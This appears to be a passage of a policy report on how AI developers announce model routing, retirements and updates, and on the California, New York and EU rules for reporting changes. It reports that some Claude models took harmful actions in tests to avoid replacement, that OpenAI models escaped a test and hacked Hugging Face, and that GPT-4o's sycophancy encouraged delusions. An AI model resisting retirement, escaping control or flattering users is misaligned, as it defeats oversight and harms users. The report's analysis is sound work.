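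The same day, Altman told users on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he later admitted the company had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. By 12 August all paying users had GPT-4o in their menu by default, but free users did not get it back. Paying users could also choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5.

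On 12 August, VentureBeat reported, Altman also promised that if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o, "we will give plenty of notice". He did not define "plenty". That day's release note repeats the sentences before and after the promise almost word for word but leaves the promise out, so OpenAI's official record contained no commitment to give notice. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### What users objected to

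Much of the anger was about the decision to remove the older models. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 too different. Another wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. A month's notice would have given these users time to adjust or move to the API, but they would still have lost the model.

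Other complaints concerned the lack of warning, which Platformer reports "only worsened the sting". Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarizes, saw an ethical difficulty. OpenAI had reason to make ChatGPT more careful with personal decisions, but suddenly withdrawing that support could hurt people who already relied on it for advice. OpenAI could have reduced this harm by announcing the decision earlier.

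Willison thought experienced users disliked GPT-5's router because it made answers much less predictable. They wanted to choose the model themselves, and paying users could do so by selecting GPT-5 Thinking. But users who were happy to let OpenAI choose might still want to know which model had written an answer, especially before relying on it.

### Rerouting sensitive conversations

OpenAI gave advance notice of its plan for the next major use of the router. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. It wanted to preview its plans for the next 120 days so that people would not have to wait for each launch to learn about them.

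However, OpenAI added no entry to either set of release notes when it began testing the system, and users found out for themselves. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), which a user wrote on 28 September, dates the public discovery to 27 September. The user found that messages meant for GPT-5 Auto were going to "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. The words "previously undisclosed" in the title are only partly fair, since OpenAI had disclosed its plan for routing, but not the start of the test or the existence of a separate model.

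In a 28 September response quoted by Willison (2025), Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing "a new safety routing system". When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might temporarily route individual messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI first presented the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress" and that Turley's description was much broader. OpenAI may not have widened its plan, because the subtitle of the September announcement already refers to "sensitive conversations". But someone who remembered only the example of acute distress would not have expected ChatGPT to switch models in response to an ordinary emotional message.

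The switch also limited the choice of model that OpenAI had restored in August. OpenAI first mentioned safety routing in its release notes on 3 October, when it changed the destination to a retrained GPT-5 Instant. According to that entry, the routing also applied to people who had selected a non-reasoning model. A subscriber who chose GPT-4o for emotional conversations could therefore get a different model in those conversations.

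TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who objected both to the routing itself ("Adults deserve to choose the model") and to its secrecy ("silent overrides" and "secret safety routers"). Users could not turn the routing off.

OpenAI's case for switching some messages to a safer model is fairly strong. GPT-4o had encouraged some people's delusions, and a person in that state may judge poorly which model is safest. Its case for not announcing the switch in the chat is weaker, because it could have rerouted a message and labeled the answer. A label might make a distressed person feel rejected, or help people reword messages to avoid the safer model, but Turley's statement makes neither argument. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 before it reversed that policy.

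### From a router to a slider

OpenAI removed the router in stages, starting with the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. On 11 December 2025 it ended automatic switching to reasoning for users of these plans, who would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select Thinking themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes this as a quiet removal that affected hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI did announce the change, in the last paragraph of a long entry promoting GPT-5.2.

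The company said it wanted "to maximize choice". In August it had promoted the router as a way to make ChatGPT simpler, and in December it didn't explain why it now preferred to let users choose. It also didn't disclose how many questions the router had been sending to the reasoning model, so readers can't estimate how many people would now get a weaker answer because they didn't know to select Thinking. The change probably saved OpenAI money, since GPT-5.2 Instant was the cheapest model in its series, but the note doesn't mention this motive.

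Paying users kept automatic switching longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it from the main menu to a setting, and in August it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a single model with a slider. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) explains that this model, GPT-5.6 Sol, handled both quick replies and longer reasoning, which had previously required separate models. A year earlier, OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to combine them "in the near future".

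On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking, the original use of routing, for Plus and Pro users too. ChatGPT Business customers can still turn it on. OpenAI noted in the same entry that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", the most contested use of routing.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still uses safety routing. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still had a sentence about switching for safety. By November, OpenAI had removed the whole paragraph containing that sentence, including the explanation that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level. The company may have ended safety routing or only shortened the page. The page has no revision log, and the September release note remains the clearest public statement on the subject.

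### The six questions

The table covers seven notices about routing and the removal or return of models. The third row combines Altman's posts with the 12 August release note.

| Notice | What changed? | When and for whom? | Why? | Test and result? | Who decided? | Limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025, older models removed | Models and replacements | At the switch to GPT-5 | To simplify ChatGPT | No | No | No |
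| 8 Aug 2025, router fault | Fault, unspecified fixes | Part of 7 Aug, users not specified | Cause not given | No | No | Weaker answers |
| 8 to 12 Aug 2025, GPT-4o returns | Yes | Paying users | User demand | No | No | May end later |
| 28 Sept 2025, safety routing | In outline | No start date or share of users | Extra care | Still testing, no results | No | No |
| 3 Oct 2025, new destination | Yes | From that day, ChatGPT users | Faster help | "Just as well" as Thinking, no figures | No | No |
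| 11 Dec 2025, switching ends | Yes | Free and Go | More choice | No | No | No |
| 14 Sept 2026, switching ends | Yes, except for safety | Plus and Pro | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI usually explained what it was changing and for whom, and did so better than in many of its notes on new model versions, but it gave much less evidence. It did not report how often the router chose well in any of the seven notices, although it was already using measured correctness to train the router.

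### Labels that show which model answered

On 8 August 2025, Altman promised more transparency about "which model is answering a given query". Seven weeks later, Turley made a weaker commitment on safety routing, writing that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

Users have to suspect a switch before they ask about one. The routing also applies to single messages, so ChatGPT may have returned to the usual model by the time someone asks. It could then correctly name the "active" model without identifying the one that wrote the earlier reply. Labeling every message with the model that wrote it would avoid both problems.

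The label showing which model wrote a message can also be wrong. In August 2026, subscribers complained that ChatGPT was answering with a small model, GPT-5.5 mini, when they had selected GPT-5.6 Sol or Pro. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that affected messages were still labelled "5.6 Sol used", although their technical data listed the small model. Another user in the thread said they had been reporting the problem to customer support since 10 July. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), a user found the same mismatch and had seen no notice about a usage limit. Their access returned to normal on 26 August.

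OpenAI's staff replied in the first thread that the company may temporarily limit access to some models "based on account activity", even for paying customers. They said they couldn't give details of the checks but had "worked on improving this behaviour". They didn't address why the label showed the wrong model's name, which the possible need to keep the checks secret to stop abuse doesn't justify. According to the October help page, ChatGPT notifies users of temporary restrictions. This may be a later fix, because the users who complained in August had received no such notice.

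OpenAI has been more open about rerouting in cybersecurity, though not from the start. In 2026 it began sending high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains the rule and notes that the company was still refining its in-product notifications. In a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another forum thread, OpenAI promised to add notices to every version of Codex. Programmers could therefore be rerouted before all the notices were in place.

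For some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI now warns users that extra safety checks may take time. It offers them a faster model, which it says may be less capable, so they can decide whether to wait or switch before a weaker model answers. OpenAI's notices about emotional conversations don't describe a similar message.

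## Notices that a model will be withdrawn

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. Some developers make firmer promises to companies that build software on their models through an API, because a sudden withdrawal can break those companies' products.

### What the policies promise

The table compares the API rules in OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*, along with Google's recent practice.

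| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants and image models, possibly 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | None stated |
| Who gets the notice | Active customers by email, everyone else on the website | Active customers by email, everyone else on the website | Readers of its website, sometimes customers by email |
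| Recommended replacement | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Requests that name the old model | Fail | Fail | Used to fail, but now often go to a successor |

OpenAI may give shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it. A government can also force a withdrawal that no policy covers. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the month of its release. Anthropic now lists the model as active.

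Anthropic also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2 this is 9 November 2027, so customers can plan much further ahead than 60 days. But these dates apply only where Anthropic runs the service itself. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, sets its own schedule for Claude.

Google's two sets of documentation don't always agree. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported that one page listed no shutdown date for the model and another listed 20 October 2026.

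### How much notice customers got

The table covers twelve API withdrawals that developers announced in 2025 and 2026, some of which have not yet taken effect. The last two Google rows come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's changelog.

| Model | Notice | Withdrawal | Days | Current minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 preview | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 91 | About 2 weeks |
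| OpenAI, GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 6 months |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 6 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 | 60 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 76 | 60 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 | 60 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 | 60 days |
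| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 | None |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 Feb 2026 | 9 Mar 2026 | 11 | None |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 0 | None |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 | None |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 1 Dec 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 14 | None |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises six months' notice before generally available models are withdrawn, but it gives about half that, 92 days, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The promise was already on the page in early August 2026, ten weeks before the notice. OpenAI may have had a safety or compliance reason for moving faster, but it gives none there.

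Anthropic has always given at least its minimum of 60 days' notice, but it used to give much more. It gave 181 days for Claude 2 in January 2025 and 189 for Opus 3 that June. All six of its notices since December 2025 have given 60 to 62 days. In August 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* still attributed the 60-day period for the Claude 1 models to their "limited usage", but popular models now normally get a period that short too.

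Google's notice periods have become very short. On 18 September 2026, it wrote that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available "until further notice". It deprecated two of them 45 days later. In October it introduced Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model, and by the withdrawal date customers will have had it for 63 days. Google may have warned customers about Gemini 3.7 Flash by email, but its changelog has no warning before the day the redirection began.

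### Requests that pass to a successor

Google could argue that customers need less notice if their requests keep working. Its December 2025 policy described a shut-down model as "completely turned off", so software that still named it would have failed. In October 2026 Google instead redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and it has since extended this to the 2.5 models.

For the customer, redirecting requests to another model has the same effect as putting new weights under an old name. Suppose a pharmacy had checked in 2025 that its chatbot, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recommended a dose without a warning. When Gemini 3.8 Flash began answering the chatbot's requests on 1 December 2026, the result of that check no longer applied to the product, even though the pharmacy had changed nothing.

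Redirection doesn't guarantee that software keeps working. Google warned that the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro brought several "breaking API changes", including the removal of settings that some programs use.

OpenAI also moves ChatGPT users to successor models. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions) now continue with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models. Someone who had spent weeks adjusting those instructions to suit GPT-4o may have to start again.

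Customers who choose a replacement themselves can find that the developer recommends a different model while they are still testing the first. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5 in June 2026, it recommended GPT-5.5, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on its forum. By August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November GPT-6.1 Sol. Each new model may be better than the last, but a company that needs two months to test a model could have started over twice before the deadline.

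The recommended replacement may also be withdrawn soon. OpenAI told users of "chatgpt-4o-latest" to move to "gpt-5.1-chat-latest" by 17 February 2026. It announced the retirement of "gpt-5.1-chat-latest" 64 days after that date and shut it down on 23 July.

In the same thread, a customer asked whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI retired the dated snapshot, and whether switching to it was a safe way to migrate. In August, OpenAI's table listed only the dated name for retirement. By November it listed both, so anyone who had switched to the undated name would have to move again.

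Anthropic updates the replacements it recommends for models it has already retired. Its deprecations page now lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for Claude Instant, which Anthropic retired in November 2024, almost a year before Haiku 4.5 came out. In August 2025 the same table listed Claude Haiku 3. The new entry is more useful to customers who still have to migrate, but the table no longer shows what Anthropic advised at the time.

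### What notices tell customers about the successor

Most API notices name the replacement but include little about its behavior. In April 2026 OpenAI emailed customers about a large group of retirements, giving improved reliability and simpler model selection as the reasons. The text appears in *Deprecation notice* on its forum. In its documentation, OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models' "outputs, latency, and cost" themselves. Anthropic also tells customers to test the replacement and links to migration guides.

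Google's notices are more specific about cost. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google warned that the successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, can use more tokens on thinking, which can raise costs and slow answers. In a 2024 email about Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, it recommended the replacement as "faster and more cost-efficient". Neither notice compares the models' safety.

System cards include safety results, but they usually compare a new model with its recent predecessors. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers who still use GPT-4o snapshots from 2024. To learn how the two differ on self-harm, for instance, a customer would have to link scores across several cards, and those scores may not be comparable. A direct comparison would require running the same current tests on both models, which only OpenAI can do once the old one is withdrawn.

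In ChatGPT, the October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna did much worse than GPT-5.6 Luna in tests of whether a model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally. A company whose homework app runs on GPT-4o would want to see how GPT-6 Luna compares with GPT-4o on those tests before moving thousands of students to it. A retirement notice could include a few such scores, or at least link to them.

### The final retirement of GPT-4o

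OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it kept to that date. Users had 15 days' notice, though business customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April. OpenAI had announced the retirement of GPT-5 about three months ahead, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), and it later gave o3 users 90 days' notice.

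In OpenAI's defense, GPT-4o's users had known since August that the company wanted to retire the model. OpenAI (2026) said in its notice that it had brought GPT-4o back for people who "needed more time" to adapt and who liked its warmth. It said it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now pick a "Friendly" style or adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

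OpenAI also justified the decision by saying that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates demand. Thurrott notes that only paying subscribers had a model menu, so most of the users counted couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. A daily figure also leaves out people who used the model once or twice a week.

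*OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* estimates that 0.1 percent of users is roughly 800,000 people, assuming about 800 million users in total. OpenAI didn't specify which total it had used to calculate the percentage.

Some of these users were very upset. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of failing to give the "plenty of notice" it had promised. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) quotes a subscriber who had paid for both ChatGPT and the API and wrote, "Now, it's over." *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that other users tried to build their own substitutes.

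OpenAI acknowledged in the notice that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users" and said that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use. It didn't explain why 15 days' notice was enough.

OpenAI also wrote that there were no API changes "at this time", which may have suggested to users that they could keep using the model through the API. But it had announced in November that "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version used in ChatGPT, would shut down on 17 February, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. After that, the API had only GPT-4o snapshots from 2024, which could answer quite differently from the model people wanted to keep.

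OpenAI did not include safety among its reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Lawsuits had focused on the model's sycophancy, and OpenAI's tests had found GPT-5 much less sycophantic. Citing this would have made a better argument for retiring GPT-4o than low usage, and would have usefully warned people about to recreate it. OpenAI may have avoided the subject because of the lawsuits, or because safety played no part in the decision. Instead, it promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" in newer models, mostly in response to complaints about GPT-4o's successors.

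*Request for transparency + model choice after removal of GPT-4o*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, calls for notices inside the app and documentation of how safety training changes a model's tone. With such documentation, subscribers could have judged whether the "Friendly" setting was likely to bring back what they missed.

### Anthropic's promise to keep retired models

A retired model still exists if the company that built it keeps the weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked OpenAI whether it would keep or delete GPT-4o's weights. OpenAI doesn't say which in its retirement notices for the model.

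In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models used heavily inside the company from then on. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcripts with the company's analysis. Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences.

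Anthropic gave four reasons:

- **Safety.** In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means, such as arguing for its continued existence, but misbehaved when it had no other option.
- **Users.** Some people value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- **Research.** Scientists can learn from older models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
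- **Model welfare.** Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this its most speculative reason.

Anthropic can keep its promise to store the weights of withdrawn models at little cost. Keeping a model available is expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models a company serves. Storing the weights doesn't give anyone access to a model, but it allows Anthropic to make the model available again later.

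Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's responses were generally neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who had become attached to a model. The company then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still choose it on claude.ai, and others can apply for API access. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. Anthropic made no similar promise for other models, and requests to most models it has retired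 since then fail.

It is hard to know what the interviews measure. Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers. A model trained on human text may also write movingly about its own end whether or not it has any experiences. Some observers see the project as humanizing the models, as in The Decoder's article *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

Others think Anthropic has done too little. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their retirement. Newer ones are less averse, which Starlight suspects is a damaging adaptation to an "unhealthy relationship to the lab". But Anthropic had written that it would address shutdown avoidance partly by training models to view retirement more positively. Such training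 should weaken the aversion, and weaker aversion doesn't show whether the models are better or worse off.

The safety reason doesn't depend on settling this question. If a model behaves worse when it expects deletion, a credible promise to keep its weights may reduce that behavior. Anthropic hasn't reported a test in which models told of the promise behaved better than models that weren't, which would be the most direct evidence of this effect.

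### What researchers lose

Anthropic's deprecation page lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the drawbacks of retirement. For example, one team might have found in 2025 that a model encouraged delusions in 60 of 1,000 test conversations, while a second team gets 20 in 1,000 with the successor. The new model may be safer, or the second team's grader may be more lenient. If both models were available, the second team could run the same test on each. Once the old model is withdrawn, the second team can regrade the first team's conversations if they were saved, but it can't test how the old model would reply to different messages.

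Researchers have less and less time to study a model before it is withdrawn or replaced. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly one year, which is often less time than researchers need to run a study, publish it and have another team repeat it. Researchers who began studying Gemini 3.7 Flash on launch day had 56 days before a different model started answering their prompts. If they missed the changelog entry, they could have mixed two models' answers in one set of results.

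New teams can lose access even earlier. From 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so newcomers could not use them to check published results. Google Cloud also blocks new access to a model a month before retiring it.

OpenAI offers some customers dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but they have to arrange this with its sales team, and most academic groups probably can't afford it. Anthropic's arrangement for Opus 3, in which researchers can apply for access, would suit them better. It could also work for models that few people use, because a developer wouldn't need to keep them running all the time. It could load the stored weights for a few days each year and run the experiments that researchers had submitted.

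## When AI laws and company frameworks require a change to be reported

Until recently, AI developers decided for themselves whether an update needed an addendum, a release note or nothing. California has required public reports on some updated models since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers report mainly to a regulator, which has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. These rules mostly cover severe dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, so they are poorly suited to faults like flattery or carelessness.

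### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report.

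California's SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a report. JD Supra's guide *California SB 53* advises developers to define the term in their internal policies. California's Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions every year, but "substantially modified" isn't among them.

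The computing total in the definition of a frontier model includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so the legislature evidently regarded post-training as a material change. A developer could argue that a material change isn't necessarily a substantial one.

Under this way of counting, a model can also become a frontier model after launch. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later retrains it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies to the new version. Companies rarely publish these totals, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered, especially a smaller one such as GPT-6 Luna.

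Even a complete report would answer few of the six questions. It must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers don't have to explain what they changed or why, or compare the new version with the old one. If the law had applied to the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published a valid report without mentioning sycophancy, the A/B test or its testers' doubts.

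SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't explicitly require the developer to keep a revision log for a system card, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't request these reports, and the state will publish only anonymized, combined information about them.

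SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly, covering catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the definition did not cover the summer's security incident involving OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers this gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

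Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a missing report, and only large developers face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original act did not require a transparency report and that the new requirement mirrors SB 53. As in California, the requirement applies to new or "substantially modified" frontier models. Companies that only build products on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

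New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed substantially, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the act also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to adopt rules. That office could presumably publish its own test for substantial changes, or at least some examples.

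New York gives developers less time to report incidents. The governor's memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), sets a limit of 72 hours after a company determines that a critical incident has occurred.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with transparency and incident-reporting rules, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such state laws may have passed partly because they require little that is new. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

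### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

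A developer must keep its model documentation and model reports up to date. Model documentation contains technical facts about a model, for regulators and for companies that build on it. A model report, which goes to the European Commission's AI Office, explains why the developer considers a model's systemic risks acceptable.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties in California and the EU. Under the framework, the company will update a model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses of the model, and a serious incident.

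Under the Code, a developer that deliberately makes such a change has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The developer should send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days. It has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may never learn that it updated the report.

OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't do so if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI releases new models often enough that it could use the last exception regularly, though each new model would need its own report.

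The EU's incident rules are the most relevant to a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy. They count an incident as serious if a model directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to a person's health, which under the Code includes mental health. If a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking medication and that person died, the developer might have to report it to the AI Office within ten days. In California the same death would probably not qualify, because nobody had lost control of the model in the usual sense.

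| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Same threshold, for models available in New York | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger for a report | New or "substantially modified" model | Same | New model, or the case for accepting its risks no longer holds |
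| Deadline | Release day | Release day | Before release, for deliberate changes |
| Reader | Public | Public | AI Office, sometimes a public summary |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

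For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is €300 million.

### How companies decide when to test again

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have their own policies for severe risks, which they adopted before these laws took effect. Under these policies, the decision to retest an updated model for dangerous capabilities depends mostly on whether the model has become more capable.

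The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model the company releases, but it covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers retrain it, can also require a new assessment if the change means the old one no longer applies.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it "may" run "lighter-touch model evaluations" when it releases an updated model. The results could show that the company needs more safeguards or a new model report. But OpenAI doesn't commit to running these evaluations or specify which tests they include.

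In the same document, OpenAI doesn't explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", although SB 53 requires it to. The passage on updating model reports comes closest, but OpenAI limits it to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI might argue that the passage also meets SB 53's requirement, because elsewhere it treats EU model reports and Californian transparency reports as the same thing, but it doesn't say so.

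In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the testing thresholds it had applied to Claude Opus 4.1 with regular Risk Reports covering all its public models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the interval between reports as three to six months. The February policy also required Anthropic to publish an analysis between reports if it released a significantly more capable model. Anthropic revised its approach to these "off-cycle updates" in May.

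A fixed schedule is a sensible way to catch gradual change, since Anthropic has to reconsider the risks even if no single update seemed important. But users could be using a changed model for months before the next report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, also covers only the most severe harms, such as "existential threats". Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

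Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses updates more directly. In the September 2025 version, Google committed to assess a new frontier model's risks before its first public release. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. As with "substantially", the company decides what "meaningful" and "materially" mean.

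### Three changes under these rules

Three of the incidents described earlier involved a new personality from post-training (GPT-4o in April 2025), a line added to a system prompt (Claude Code in April 2026) and a lower default reasoning effort (Claude Code in March 2026). The table shows how the rules would probably apply if a company made the same changes to a covered model today.

| Rule | New personality | One-line prompt edit | Lower reasoning effort |
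|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: public report | Depends on the developer's view of "substantially" | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| EU: updated model report | Only if it undermines the risk assessment | Very unlikely | No |
| OpenAI: fresh tests | Optional, unless capability rises sharply | No | No |
| Anthropic: fresh analysis | In the next Risk Report, or sooner for a big gain in capability | None specifically | None specifically |
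| Google: fresh assessment | Only if the model is meaningfully more capable | No | No |

Only the new personality might require a public report. If retraining produces a version that encourages people's delusions, most users would call the change substantial, but SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk. A developer could argue in good faith that a warmer tone doesn't make a model better at designing weapons or escaping control, so the change isn't substantial under the law. Two companies could make the same change and disagree about whether it is substantial, and both might be following their published frameworks.

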